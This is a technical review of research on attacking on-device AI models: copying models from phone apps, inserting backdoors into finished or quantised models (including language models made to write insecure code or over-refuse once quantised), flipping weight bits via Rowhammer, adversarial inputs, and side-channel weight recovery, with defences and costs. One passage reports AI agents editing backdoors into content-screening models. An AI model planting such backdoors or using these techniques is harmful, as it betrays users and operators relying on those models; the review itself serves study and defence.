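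An attacker who reuses an app's model can query it without limit, whereas a cloud service could restrict queries. Ren and colleagues used such queries to attack an app that estimates whether a person is smiling. They ran face photos through it, used the answers to train an imitation of its model, and altered photos until they fooled the imitation. The altered photos also fooled the real model 11% of the time when the imitation was trained on 3,000 photos, and 42% of the time when it was trained on 24,000.

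### iPhones

Apple's store is harder to study because the company does not readily give outsiders the files inside an app. Hu and colleagues collected 2,907 iPhone apps up to September 2022, including some added because they were likely to use AI, and found 1,883 models in 334 of them. Among the 2,312 top free apps in the sample, 190 (8%) contained models.

Apple's Core ML was the most common format, accounting for 37% of the models that Hu and colleagues could classify. Outsiders can read the structure of a Core ML model, but its weights are hard to extract. A developer can undo this protection by also releasing the model in a less protected format. Hu and colleagues compared the iPhone and Android versions of the apps and found 62 models that were in Core ML on the iPhone and in LiteRT's format on Android, where outsiders can easily read the weights.

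The study's best-known percentage, 75%, is the average success rate of altered inputs against ten Core ML models. The study does not report what share of iPhone apps leave their models exposed.

### Similar percentages, different counts

In *THEMIS*, researchers could add a watermark, a hidden mark that helps an owner prove that a copy is theirs, to models in 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81.14%). They had to extract the model, alter it and rebuild the app, so outsiders could evidently copy the models in those 327 apps. The researchers worked only with LiteRT models, so the result does not cover apps that use other engines.

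| Study | Percentage | Out of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 41% | 1,468 Android apps with models | Apps that stored models unencrypted |
| Sun and colleagues | 62% | 29 apps whose AI feature the researchers could start | Apps whose encrypted model they recovered from memory |
| Nayan and colleagues | 48.81% | About 16,500 model files | Unprotected files, including repeated copies |
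| Nayan and colleagues | 33.83% | About 3,000 distinct models | Unprotected models, each counted once |
| Ren and colleagues | 82.73% | 1,511 Android apps | Apps whose AI feature outsiders could reuse |
| Hu and colleagues | 75% | Altered inputs to 10 Core ML models | Average rate at which the inputs fooled the models |
| *THEMIS* | 81.14% | 403 Android apps | Apps to which researchers could add a watermark |

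The 41% figure is the closest estimate of how many apps leave a model open to simple copying. For Google Play alone, the figure is about 74%. Both figures are more than six years old.

### Why compiled models are harder to recover

Most apps ship a model file with a general-purpose engine that reads it. A developer can instead use a deep-learning compiler, such as TVM, to turn the model into a program for a particular type of processor. The app then has no file that lists the layers. The compiler turns their calculations into machine instructions and may merge or reorder steps to make them faster. An attacker who wants the original model must work out which instructions belong to which kind of layer, how the layers connect, and where the program keeps the weights. Software that searches for model files would probably miss compiled models, so the counts above may leave them out.

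Researchers have nevertheless recovered compiled models in the laboratory. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022) describes a tool tested on programs from eight versions of three compilers, with all optimisations switched on. It handled only programs for x86 processors, which are common in PCs but rare in phones. *DnD*, another tool from the same year, also handles programs for the Arm processors found in phones and microcontrollers. It recovered several test models perfectly and extracted models from real-world microcontrollers.

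*NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that earlier tools worked poorly on quantised models, which are common on small devices. It uses large language models to help interpret the compiled code. *NeuroScope*, by Wu, Zou and colleagues, instead analyses the program as it runs. REDLC uses machine learning to reconstruct the model, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues report near-perfect recovery.

Compiling a model therefore raises the skill needed to copy it, but this advantage is shrinking as the tools improve. Compiling also does little to stop an attacker who only wants the model's answers. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker can reuse a disguised model without understanding what is inside it.

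### Exposure and actual theft

The researchers in these studies extracted models from apps on their own phones and did not observe any thefts. Their results show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone does it.

Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same licence for a supplier's model, including one licence that 12 companies shared. This is the nearest thing to evidence of misuse, and some of these companies were probably using the model without paying. But the licence is often a separate, unprotected file inside the app, so a company can copy it without extracting the model. Model theft would be harder to spot, because a thief can encrypt the stolen model before putting it in another app.

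Apps have also changed since the most recent large sample, which ends in 2023. Phones can now run generative models, and Huang, Zheng and colleagues give the small versions of Google's Gemma 4 as an example. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, so an unencrypted copy in an app would not reveal a secret. A new count would first have to separate public models from private ones.

These percentages also cannot be applied to industrial devices or satellites, because all the studies sampled phone apps. Researchers can browse an app store's catalogue and download many of the apps for free. Manufacturers of industrial equipment may give their software only to customers, and a satellite operator can send a model straight to the spacecraft. The microcontroller experiments in *DnD* show that extraction can work outside phones, but they covered too few devices to indicate how many are exposed.

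## Experiments on altering a model, its memory or its inputs

Someone who can copy a model can often change it too. Model tampering means changing a deployed model's weights, structure or surrounding code so that its outputs change. Researchers have done this by editing model files and flipping bits in the memory that holds the weights. Others have altered only the model's inputs.

### Adding a backdoor to a finished model

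A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is in the input. Attackers usually build one in during training, by adding mislabelled examples that contain the trigger. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, showed that an attacker can also add one to a finished model taken from an app, without retraining it or seeing its training data. They attached a small second network that detects the trigger. The altered model gives an answer the attacker chose when the trigger is detected, and its usual answer otherwise.

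The researchers tested the trigger detector on photos from 30 people. For the most recognisable of three triggers, it classified 93.5% of the photos correctly. The paper's summary presents this as the rate at which the backdoor can be triggered, but the figure also counts photos without the trigger that the detector correctly ignored. The detector caught the trigger in 89.3% of the photos that contained it. For the other two triggers, the rates were 58.1% and 73.2%.

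Li, Hua and colleagues tested how many apps would still run with an altered model. They collected 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 with models in TensorFlow formats. They unpacked each of the 116, replaced its model and rebuilt the app (repackaging). Of these, 54 (47%) still ran normally, including 21 with more than 100,000 downloads. One of the 54, a traffic-sign app, classified a stop sign carrying the trigger as "no stopping". Another, a banknote reader for blind people, identified a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, flagged none of the altered apps, probably because their code had not changed.

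Of the 62 apps that resisted, 34 would not run after repackaging, typically because they check at start-up that the developer's signature is still valid. On the other 28, the attack failed for technical reasons, such as an unfamiliar file format, which the researchers think an attacker could overcome. Signature checks were therefore the only effective protection they found. Even these do not fully protect a model that the app downloads later or keeps in storage that other apps can reach. Li, Hua and colleagues recommend that the app also check the model's own signature each time it loads the file.

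In *MalModel*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid malware among a model's weights. The attack worked on 41% of the apps with on-device models.

### Why an accuracy test can miss a backdoor

Developers usually test a model on labelled examples and count the correct answers. A backdoored model handles ordinary examples normally, and the test set almost never contains the trigger, so the wrong answers do not show up. If the trigger appeared in one of 10,000 test pictures, the score would fall by only 0.01 percentage points.

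The altered models in *DeepPayload* lost between 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points of accuracy because the detector sometimes registered a trigger that was not there. A developer who compared the original and altered models on the same pictures could notice this loss. But developers who shrink a model for a small device already expect to lose a little accuracy, so a drop of about one point might not raise suspicion.

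A signature check detects any change made to the file after the developer signed it, but not a backdoor that was already in it.

### Backdoors that appear only after quantisation

Attackers can use quantisation to hide a backdoor from someone who carefully tests the original model. Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited set of values. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10.8 and 11.2, which both become 11. Many different 32-bit models therefore turn into the same 8-bit model, so an attacker can train a 32-bit model that behaves well but becomes backdoored when it is rounded to 8 bits.

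Ma and colleagues assumed that the victim downloads a backdoored model, or pays someone else to train it, and then converts it with standard tools. They tested three types of image model on three datasets. At 32 bits, the trigger had no effect on any of the models, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After conversion to 8 bits for TensorFlow Lite or PyTorch Mobile, the trigger worked almost every time. Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that changes to its software could not fix the problem, which comes from rounding itself.

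Language models are vulnerable too, and an attack on them may not need a trigger. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) attacked the compressed GGUF formats that llama.cpp and Ollama use. They trained three language models to behave normally at full precision and badly once quantised. Quantisation made insecure code more common by 88.7 percentage points, answers containing content the attacker chose by 85.0 points, and refusals of harmless requests by 30.1 points. The attack worked across nine GGUF formats, so the attacker did not have to guess which one a user would pick.

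Quantisation can also make ordinary backdoors harder to find. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), only one of five defences detected the backdoors at full precision, and it failed after conversion to 8 bits, although the backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time. A developer therefore needs to check both the original model, where detectors have a better chance of finding an ordinary backdoor, and the quantised copy, where a dormant one becomes active.

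Ma and colleagues found that adding random noise to the weights before conversion removes the dormant kind. The noise probably works by pushing some weights across a rounding boundary, which upsets the attacker's arrangement. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a more targeted correction called QVec. If W stands for the original weights and Q(W) for the quantised ones, rounding shifts the weights by

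δ = Q(W) − W.

QVec moves the original weights in the opposite direction, to W − αδ, and then quantises them. The number α sets the size of the correction. For example, if weights round to whole numbers and α is 0.5, a weight of 11.4 has a δ of −0.4 because it would normally round down to 11. QVec raises it to 11.6, which rounds up to 12. A weight of 11.1 rises only to 11.15 and still rounds to 11. The correction therefore changes the rounded values only of weights near a rounding boundary.

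In tests on image models at 8 and 4 bits, QVec cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero while keeping accuracy high. But the published procedure chooses α partly by measuring how often the attack succeeds, and a real defender seldom has examples of the attack. *ReQOR* (2026), which proposes a defence for language models, is stricter and requires defenders to fix every setting without seeing whether any attack succeeds. Yang and colleagues warn that QVec does not remove ordinary backdoors or help when the attacker supplied the quantisation tool.

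Testing the quantised model may still not be enough if the attacker can alter the chip. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes HAMLOCK, an attack that splits the backdoor between the model and the accelerator, so inspecting the model alone reveals only one part. The attacker would need to be in the chip's supply chain, for example at an outside design company or factory.

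### Changing the weights directly

An attacker can also rewrite selected weights in a finished model. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that earlier attacks of this kind relied heavily on gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in a weight or an input would change the model's output, so an attacker can use it to choose which weights to edit. Inference engines on phones normally leave out the software that calculates gradients, because an app needs only the model's output.

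TYPHON, a 2026 attack that Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe in their survey, gets around this. It rebuilds the phone's read-only model in an editable form and calculates the new weights without training. The altered model can perform worse in general, or it can contain a backdoor and still handle ordinary inputs well. The difficult part is finding the few weights that matter among millions.

AI agents can now do this kind of editing. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), agents edited backdoors into the weights of models that process pictures and text, including some that screen images for harmful content. The researchers tested whether quantisation, a common defence against backdoors, removed them. One content-screening model, edited by Claude Opus 5.5, kept a backdoor that worked every time at both 8 and 4 bits. In the other content-screening models, quantisation removed the backdoor but ruined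 the model's performance on normal inputs. One of these labelled every picture "safe" at 4 bits, so harmful pictures would pass a content filter without any trigger.

An app can detect changed weights by checking the model file's hash. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe MMGuard, a tool that adds this check and also makes a stolen model give poor answers in any other app. They could add MMGuard automatically to 37 of 43 apps. It lengthened the start-up step by 50–69%, or 449 milliseconds on average. The check protects users from a swapped file, but a phone's owner can modify the app to try to remove the check.

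### Why one flipped bit can matter

An attacker can also change the weights after the engine has copied them into memory, and a check at loading time would miss the change. The damage depends on which bit flips and on how the computer stores the weight.

A 32-bit weight uses a binary form of scientific notation, with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits. For a weight of 0.5, the exponent bits are 01111110, or 126. The computer subtracts 127 to get the power of two, so the weight is 2⁻¹. If the top exponent bit flips, the exponent bits become 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The layer adds up its inputs multiplied by their weights, so this one term becomes far larger than all the others. Flipping the lowest digit bit instead would change 0.5 by only about 0.00000006.

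A flipped bit can change an 8-bit integer weight only within a limited range, because the integer has only 256 possible values. In the usual signed format, the top bit counts as −128, so flipping it moves the weight by 128 steps. If each step represents 0.01, a weight of 0.50 is stored as 50. Flipping the top bit changes it to −78, which represents −0.78. This is wrong but still a plausible size for a weight.

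| How the weight is stored | Before | After the most damaging flip |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.5 | 32,768 |
| 8-bit integer, in steps of 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.78 |

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured how flipping a single bit in a weight affected the accuracy of 19 image-recognition models. Every model had at least one weight in which a single flip removed more than 90% of the model's accuracy. In most of the models, 40% to 50% of the weights had a bit that, when flipped, removed more than a tenth of the accuracy. The researchers tried every bit of every weight in the eight smallest models and used samples and shortcuts to estimate the share of vulnerable weights in the larger ones.

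The figure is close to half because many networks turn negative results into zero before passing them on, which often hides the damage when a negative weight becomes enormous. In one model that let negative results through, 99% of the weights were vulnerable.

Quantisation, which uses smaller number formats, reduced the share of vulnerable weights from about 50% to between 1% and 2% in the tests on handwritten digits. Hong and colleagues also capped the values passed between layers, which cut the share in another model from 47% to 3%. Either change may require retraining the model, and neither removes the vulnerability completely.

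### Flipping bits on real hardware

Hong and colleagues simulated an attack by a program running on the same machine as the model. The program exploits Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. Reading one row of memory cells very rapidly can make electrical charge leak from neighbouring rows and flip bits there, so the attacker does not need permission to write to the victim's memory.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out such an attack on a real graphics processor (GPU), the Nvidia A6000, which is common in workstations and can be rented in the cloud. They assumed that the attacker can run ordinary programs on a GPU shared with the victim, and that the card's error correction is off. They found eight bits they could flip across four sections of memory, and tested four of these bit flips on five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights.

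Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit and left every model with an accuracy of about 0.1% or less. ResNet50 fell from 80.26% to 0.08% with one flip and 0.02% with the other. The other two flips hit mantissa bits and had almost no effect. The researchers allowed up to 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, but with the flip they studied more closely, eight attempts were enough on average. None of the flips reached the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, although Lin and colleagues expect that a longer search would find one that does. They saw no flips on two other Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

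They recommended error correction as a defence, which stores extra bits so that the card can repair one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detect two. It slowed AI programs by 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. This defence was no longer enough a year later, when Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested four Nvidia workstation GPUs. With error correction off, they produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the earlier work. So many flips make it more likely that several fall in the same block, which is more than error correction can repair.

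With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stopped all the programs on the GPU and left it unusable until it was reset. Lin and colleagues also used these errors to gain full control of the machine. Error correction still repairs single bit flips, so it is worth keeping on, but it cannot make a GPU safe to share with an attacker.

Other attacks need only a few bit flips. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes an attack that can wreck a network by flipping the signs of a handful of weights, which the attacker can locate without any training data. Flipping a weight's sign, for example from 0.5 to −0.5, doesn't change its magnitude, so a check for unusually large weights would miss it. SecurityWeek's *OneFlip* reports an attack in which one flipped bit plants a backdoor without reducing normal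 performance. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models compiled into programs are also widely vulnerable to bit flips.

The GPUs in these two hardware studies are not phone, microcontroller or satellite chips. Researchers have used Rowhammer on phones, as *GPUHammer* notes, but to attack other software rather than to alter a model. Many edge devices also use 8-bit weights, which a single bit flip damages less. A Rowhammer attacker needs to run a program on the device. That isn't possible if the device runs only its owner's programs, but a customer could do it on a satellite that rents out computing time.

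On a microcontroller, an attacker with physical access may find it easier to overwrite the memory through an exposed connection than to induce faults. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rates the severity of the overwriting attacks at 6.1 out of 10 and that of physical fault attacks at 5.7, a difference that comes from how hard each is to carry out. Many microcontrollers have built-in locks that can close such connections, and manufacturers should use them before spending money on protection against induced faults.

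On any device, the inference engine can recalculate a checksum of the weights at intervals and reload the model if the checksum has changed. This works because bit flips in working memory do not alter the stored file, and it also catches flips caused by radiation. But the model may give wrong answers between checks, so a system that makes urgent decisions needs to check often.

### Altering the inputs

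An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong output. Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose these run from 0 to 1, and a very simple model multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every number by 0.01, too little to notice in any one pixel, in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15.

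Real networks are more complicated, and the attacker needs gradients to know which way to change each pixel. Inference engines on phones do not supply gradients, so early attackers altered pictures to fool a similar model and hoped the pictures would also fool the one in the app. In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) tried this on ten Android apps. They fooled every model at least some of the time, but only 23% of the altered pictures worked.

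Many developers adapt a public model instead of training their own, and Huang and Chen (2022) made better use of this in *Smart App Attack*. An attacker who identifies the public model can build a close imitation of the app's version. According to Huang, Zheng and colleagues, this attack succeeded on 38 of 53 Android apps (72%). All 53 apps used models adapted from existing ones, so the percentage does not apply to apps in general.

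A broader sample of 245 models from 62,583 apps gave a lower figure. In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that existing attack methods worked directly on only 16 of the models (6.53%). They raised this to 116 (47.35%), partly by building suitable data to train imitations of models they could not inspect.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, later built a tool that recovers the missing gradients by converting a TensorFlow Lite model back into a form that supports them. Attacks using the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks that used imitations, and the changes to the input were a hundred times smaller. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe another tool, TIM, which also rebuilds the app's code for preparing inputs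 and interpreting outputs, so that testers can attack the model under the same conditions as in the app. The lack of gradients on a phone is therefore little protection once someone has extracted the model.

Quantisation does not reliably protect models either. Earlier studies found that quantised models resist altered inputs about as well as full-precision ones, or better. But in *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) report that a two-step attack designed for quantised models on microcontrollers outperforms earlier methods.

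The success rates of digital attacks may overstate the danger to an app that takes its images from a camera. Blur, noise and compression can erase changes too small to see, so an attacker who cannot feed a file directly into the app would probably have to alter the scene more visibly. A backdoor avoids this problem because the attacker can choose a trigger that the camera picks up reliably. In *DeepPayload*, the triggers were real objects photographed at different distances and angles.

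Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on running models on devices and found no defence aimed at adversarial inputs. Developers can still use adversarial training, a general method that includes altered inputs in the training data. It suits small devices because the extra work happens before the model reaches them. Developers can also test a release with attacks that use gradients, as Zhou, Gao and colleagues recommend, since testing only with imitations could make the model look much safer than it is.

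### Tampering with the code around the model

An attacker can make an unmodified model give wrong answers by changing the code that prepares its inputs. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe a 2023 attack in which Sang and colleagues repackaged Android apps with altered code for resizing, rotating or adjusting the colours of a picture. The model then received distorted pictures and performed worse, and some changes also slowed it down. Checking the model file's hash would not detect this attack, so the app has to check its own code as well as the model. On a satellite, operators should sign the image-processing software as carefully as the weights.

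### Making a model slower and hungrier

An energy-latency attack makes a model run slower or use more power, without necessarily changing its answers. Some accelerators save work by skipping multiplications by zero. If 70% of the values in a layer are zero, such a chip does 30% of the multiplications. If an attack reduced the zeros to 40%, the chip would do 60% of them, twice as many.

In another 2023 experiment, described by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, Wang and colleagues adapted this idea to phones. They added examples to the training data that made the model produce fewer zeros, then ran it on mobile processors with a simulated continuous stream of inputs. Energy use and delay increased, but accuracy did not fall. The attacker needs some control over training, and the attack has little effect on a chip that performs multiplications by zero instead of skipping them.

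Accuracy tests cannot detect this attack, but developers can detect it by running each new model on the target device before release and comparing its energy use and speed with the previous version's. This check matters most where the device already runs close to its limits, as on the satellite whose computer reached its temperature limit during ordinary inference.

### Could an attacker get this access?

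Huang, Zheng and colleagues set out the main objection to these experiments, which is that many assume access that is hard to get in practice, such as control over what a victim photographs. Attacks that change an app's model or code often depend on the victim installing a repackaged version. Android will not accept that version as an update to the genuine app, because the attacker cannot sign it with the developer's key. The 54 apps in *DeepPayload* ran with an altered model on the researchers' devices, but an attacker would still have to persuade other people to install the altered apps.

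The objection is much weaker when the phone's user is the attacker. The 54 apps included a parental-control app, an attendance checker and one that confirms whether a patient has taken medication. The people these apps monitor have a reason to cheat, and they hold the phone, can install a repackaged version and control what the camera records. The same is true of a fraudster facing a bank's identity check. For such checks, a company should not rely only on the result from the user's phone, and could repeat the check on its own server.

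Attacks through published models avoid the problem because the victim downloads the model willingly. By 2025, people had shared more than 70,000 models in the type of GGUF format that Egashira and colleagues attacked. Volunteers often quantise and upload other people's models, and may unknowingly pass on one that has been maliciously altered.

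## Experiments on side channels that reveal a model

An attacker who cannot open the model file or read the device's memory may still learn about the model by observing the hardware that runs it. A large layer takes longer to compute than a small one, and a chip's power use varies with the numbers it processes. A side channel is a leak of information through timing, power use, electromagnetic emissions or shared hardware. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, point out that side-channel attacks do not rely on software vulnerabilities, so updating the inference engine does not stop them.

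In most of these experiments, the attacker tries to recover either the model's architecture or its weights. The architecture consists of the network's layers, their types and sizes, and how they connect. An attacker who has only the architecture must still train the model, which takes data and computing time, but one who also has the weights can run an exact copy. The architecture is much easier to recover, because a network may have dozens of layers but millions of weights.

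*Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes software side channels from physical ones. An attacker can exploit a software side channel by running a program on the device or timing its responses, but must be close enough to measure the hardware to exploit a physical one.

### Watching from inside the device

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory that it can read faster than main memory. Programs on the same processor often share this cache, so one program can infer what another has been doing from the speed of its own reads. Lee and colleagues (2022) used this on edge devices to learn a model's architecture and the size of its input images, but not its weights. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, this information made model extraction up to 5.8 times as effective as an attack without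 it, and the image size helped most.

Knowing a model's architecture helps an attacker because it rules out many alternatives. Mohammadi and colleagues describe Cache Telepathy, an attack on server processors that reduced the number of possible architectures for one well-known image model from 5.4 trillion to 16.

Compiling a model with TVM removes its list of layers. Kim and colleagues (2024) reconstructed that list on an Arm Mali G52, a phone-type graphics processor, using runtime profiles, which record how long each operation takes. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that the attack identified architectures with 100% accuracy when the compiler's optimisation level was fixed, and with 97.2% accuracy when the names of the operations were hidden. An attacker who can read the profile can therefore infer nearly everything about the architecture from the durations alone.

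Timing can also reveal something about the input, because accelerators that skip multiplications by zero finish sooner on some inputs than on others. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that used these differences to predict the model's answer.

Isakov and colleagues expect software side channels to be less useful on edge devices than in the cloud, because an edge device usually serves one user. But they expect this to change as devices run several models with different owners or privileges.

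### How power use can reveal a weight

A chip uses power when bits in its circuits switch between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer multiplies a known input of 5 by a secret weight. If the weight is 3, the product is 15, or 00001111 in binary, which contains four ones. If the weight is 4, the product is 20, or 00010100, which contains two. An observer who detected that difference could tell the two weights apart. An input of 6 would not help, because the products, 18 and 24, both contain two ones.

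Attackers record many inferences with different inputs and look for the weight that best fits all the recordings, called traces. In an early experiment on an unprotected FPGA design, about 200 power traces were enough. In 2019, Batina and colleagues recovered architectures and weights from microcontrollers, although *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) notes that weight recovery failed on the 32-bit microcontroller.

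### Weights from Nvidia's Jetson boards

Nvidia's Jetson boards put a small GPU in devices such as cameras and drones. A GPU is a harder target than a microcontroller because it does many calculations at once and their signals overlap. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) still recovered weights from two Jetson boards by measuring electromagnetic emissions. They assumed that the attacker can open the device, already knows the model's architecture and has an identical board to study first.

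On the Jetson Nano, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition model, using up to 20 million traces. Collecting the traces took ten days, and working out each 16-bit weight from them took six minutes. At that rate, one computer would need more than 11 years for a million weights. An attacker could divide the work among many computers, and the researchers consider a full extraction beyond their own means but feasible for a well-funded company or state.

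On the Jetson Orin Nano, which ran the model with 8-bit weights, the attack recovered only the first layer. In later layers, the chip combines four products before storing the result, so the attacker has to guess four weights together. Each weight has only 256 possible values, but four together have 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes a similar limit on another highly parallel accelerator, where an earlier attack worked only on the simplest filters.

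Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. This advice is difficult to follow for a company that sells the device, because the attacker may be the customer who owns it.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, then attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, specialised units that do much of the arithmetic in newer models. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer test network. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and one weight took only about 10,000. It contrasts these figures with the millions needed in *BarraCUDA*, but that attack also averaged about 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same board, so the typical improvement is probably closer to threefold.

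Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues also detected weight-related signals from a desktop GPU one metre away, through glass, while it ran a small language model. They assumed the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights, and used two million traces to narrow down the eighth. They say attackers cannot yet exploit this in practice. More worryingly, they say that if a developer adapts a public model by training a small set of additional weights, a thief would need to recover only that set.

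### Why a whole model is so much harder

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, tested whether these methods could recover an entire trained model. Several of these researchers had worked on *BarraCUDA*, which used random weights instead of trained ones. The new study simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. This attacker needed fewer than ten traces to extract the key of AES, a standard cipher, but 5,000 to copy an eight-layer image model closely enough to match its accuracy, and 20,000 for an 11-layer model. For a 21-layer model, even 200,000 traces were not enough.

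The attack is difficult partly because a network discards detail as it processes an input. Values in deeper layers vary less between inputs, so the attacker has less to compare.

Rounding adds to the problem. In the 16-bit format, numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078125 apart, so adding either 0.001 or 0.002 to 8 still gives 8. When a layer's running total is large, different guesses for a small weight can therefore lead to the same predicted signal.

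Real measurements also contain noise. Adding a small amount of simulated noise raised the number of traces needed by as much as a hundred times, and with a realistic amount, the first layer alone needed more than ten million. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a trained model of realistic depth from an edge device. Mohammadi and colleagues say one attack, NNLeak, extracts full models, but the two groups may differ on what counts as a realistic depth.

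Qaiss and colleagues found that an approximate copy of a model takes far fewer traces to extract than an exact one, and it may be good enough to use in place of the original or to design adversarial inputs.

### Architectures from Google's Edge TPU

Google's Edge TPU is an accelerator for small devices, and Google has not published its internal design. *TPUXtract* reports using electromagnetic emissions to identify the architectures of models running on it, with 99.91% accuracy. The models included MobileNet V3 and ResNet-50, which are large enough for real products. Earlier methods could recognise only a fixed set of models they had learned. The newer attack works through the unknown model one layer at a time, comparing it with candidate layers, so it can handle a model that nobody has profiled.

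The attacker needs physical access to the device, must know which software it uses, and must be able to run other models on it, which a locked product might not allow. The attacker does not need to see the model's answers. The researchers disclosed the weakness to Google, according to their university, NC State.

| Target | What the attacker already had | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|
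| Arm Mali G52 | Access to the runtime profile | Architecture, with 97.2–100% accuracy |
| Jetson Nano | Architecture, an identical board and known inputs | 9,564 parameters in two layers |
| Jetson Orin Nano | Architecture, an identical board and chosen inputs | 316 weights in one layer |
| Jetson Orin Nano, Tensor Cores | Architecture and chosen inputs | 288 weights in one layer |
| Google Edge TPU | Knowledge of the software and the ability to run other models | Architecture, with 99.91% accuracy |

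### When the secret is the user's data

Many edge devices run public models, whose weights are not worth stealing, but the devices' emissions can still reveal what people use them for. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues present an attack that recovers the inputs to a model running on the Edge TPU.

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, studied a small Llama model running in llama.cpp on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. From electromagnetic traces, they identified which of 50 health and privacy words, such as "cancer", the model was producing. They were right 97.2% of the time, while guessing would be right 2% of the time. For words they had not recorded beforehand, the correct word was among the top 100 candidates, out of about 128,000, in 67% of cases. They could also recover the general meaning of users'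 prompts.

The researchers obtained these results under favourable conditions. They fixed the processor's speed, and the word always came second in a two-word reply. They trained their software on more than 84,000 labelled traces and tested it on others from the same collection. An ordinary conversation on somebody else's device would probably be harder to read. Still, running a model locally may not be enough to protect patients' privacy at a clinic where strangers can get close to the device.

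### Countermeasures and their costs

Masking splits each secret number into random parts, so that no part reveals the number on its own. To store a weight of 50, a chip might pick 183 at random and store it with 123. The two add up to 306, which wraps around to 50 in 8 bits. The chip picks a new random number for each inference, so the power it uses to process one part has no fixed relationship to the weight.

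Additions can be done separately on each part of a masked value, but other steps, such as turning negative values into zero, need extra circuits. One masked FPGA design used 5.9 times the chip area of the unprotected version but was only 3.5% slower, and it passed a leakage test with 2 million traces. In *ModuloNET*, Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) redesigned a network with one-bit weights so that masking would need less hardware. This cut the two main types of FPGA logic by 34.2% and 42.6% compared with earlier protected designs.

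Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues note that attackers can defeat masking by combining several signals, and *Bake It Till You Make It* reports that heat can make even correctly masked hardware leak.

A chip can also shuffle the order of its multiplications, so that an attacker cannot tell which part of a trace belongs to which weight. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) explain in *No TPU Left Behind* that shuffling assumes a processor that does one multiplication at a time, whereas GPUs and TPUs do many at once. Masking is also unsuitable for finished accelerators, because their circuits cannot be changed.

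Their own defence works on an unmodified Edge TPU. The developer trains several versions of each layer, and the device chooses among them at random for each inference. To measure the remaining leakage, the researchers compared traces from a fixed input with traces from random inputs, using the score

t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂),

where μ is the average signal in each set, σ² its variance and N the number of traces. A score above 4.5 indicates a detectable leak. Switching between versions makes the signal vary more, which lowers the score.

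With two versions of each layer, the score for the second layer of a small digit-recognition model fell from 312 to 101, but the score for the first layer fell only from 155 to 152. The first layer handles the input directly, and the defence does not hide inputs. With eight versions that differed more from one another, the scores for most of the second layer fell below 4.5, while the first layer's score still reached 42.

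The last test used 20,000 traces, compared with 100,000 in the earlier one. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a layer that scores 4.5 with 20,000 would score about 10 with 100,000. The defence therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. It also made inference take 2.6 to 5.6 times as long and reduced accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points.

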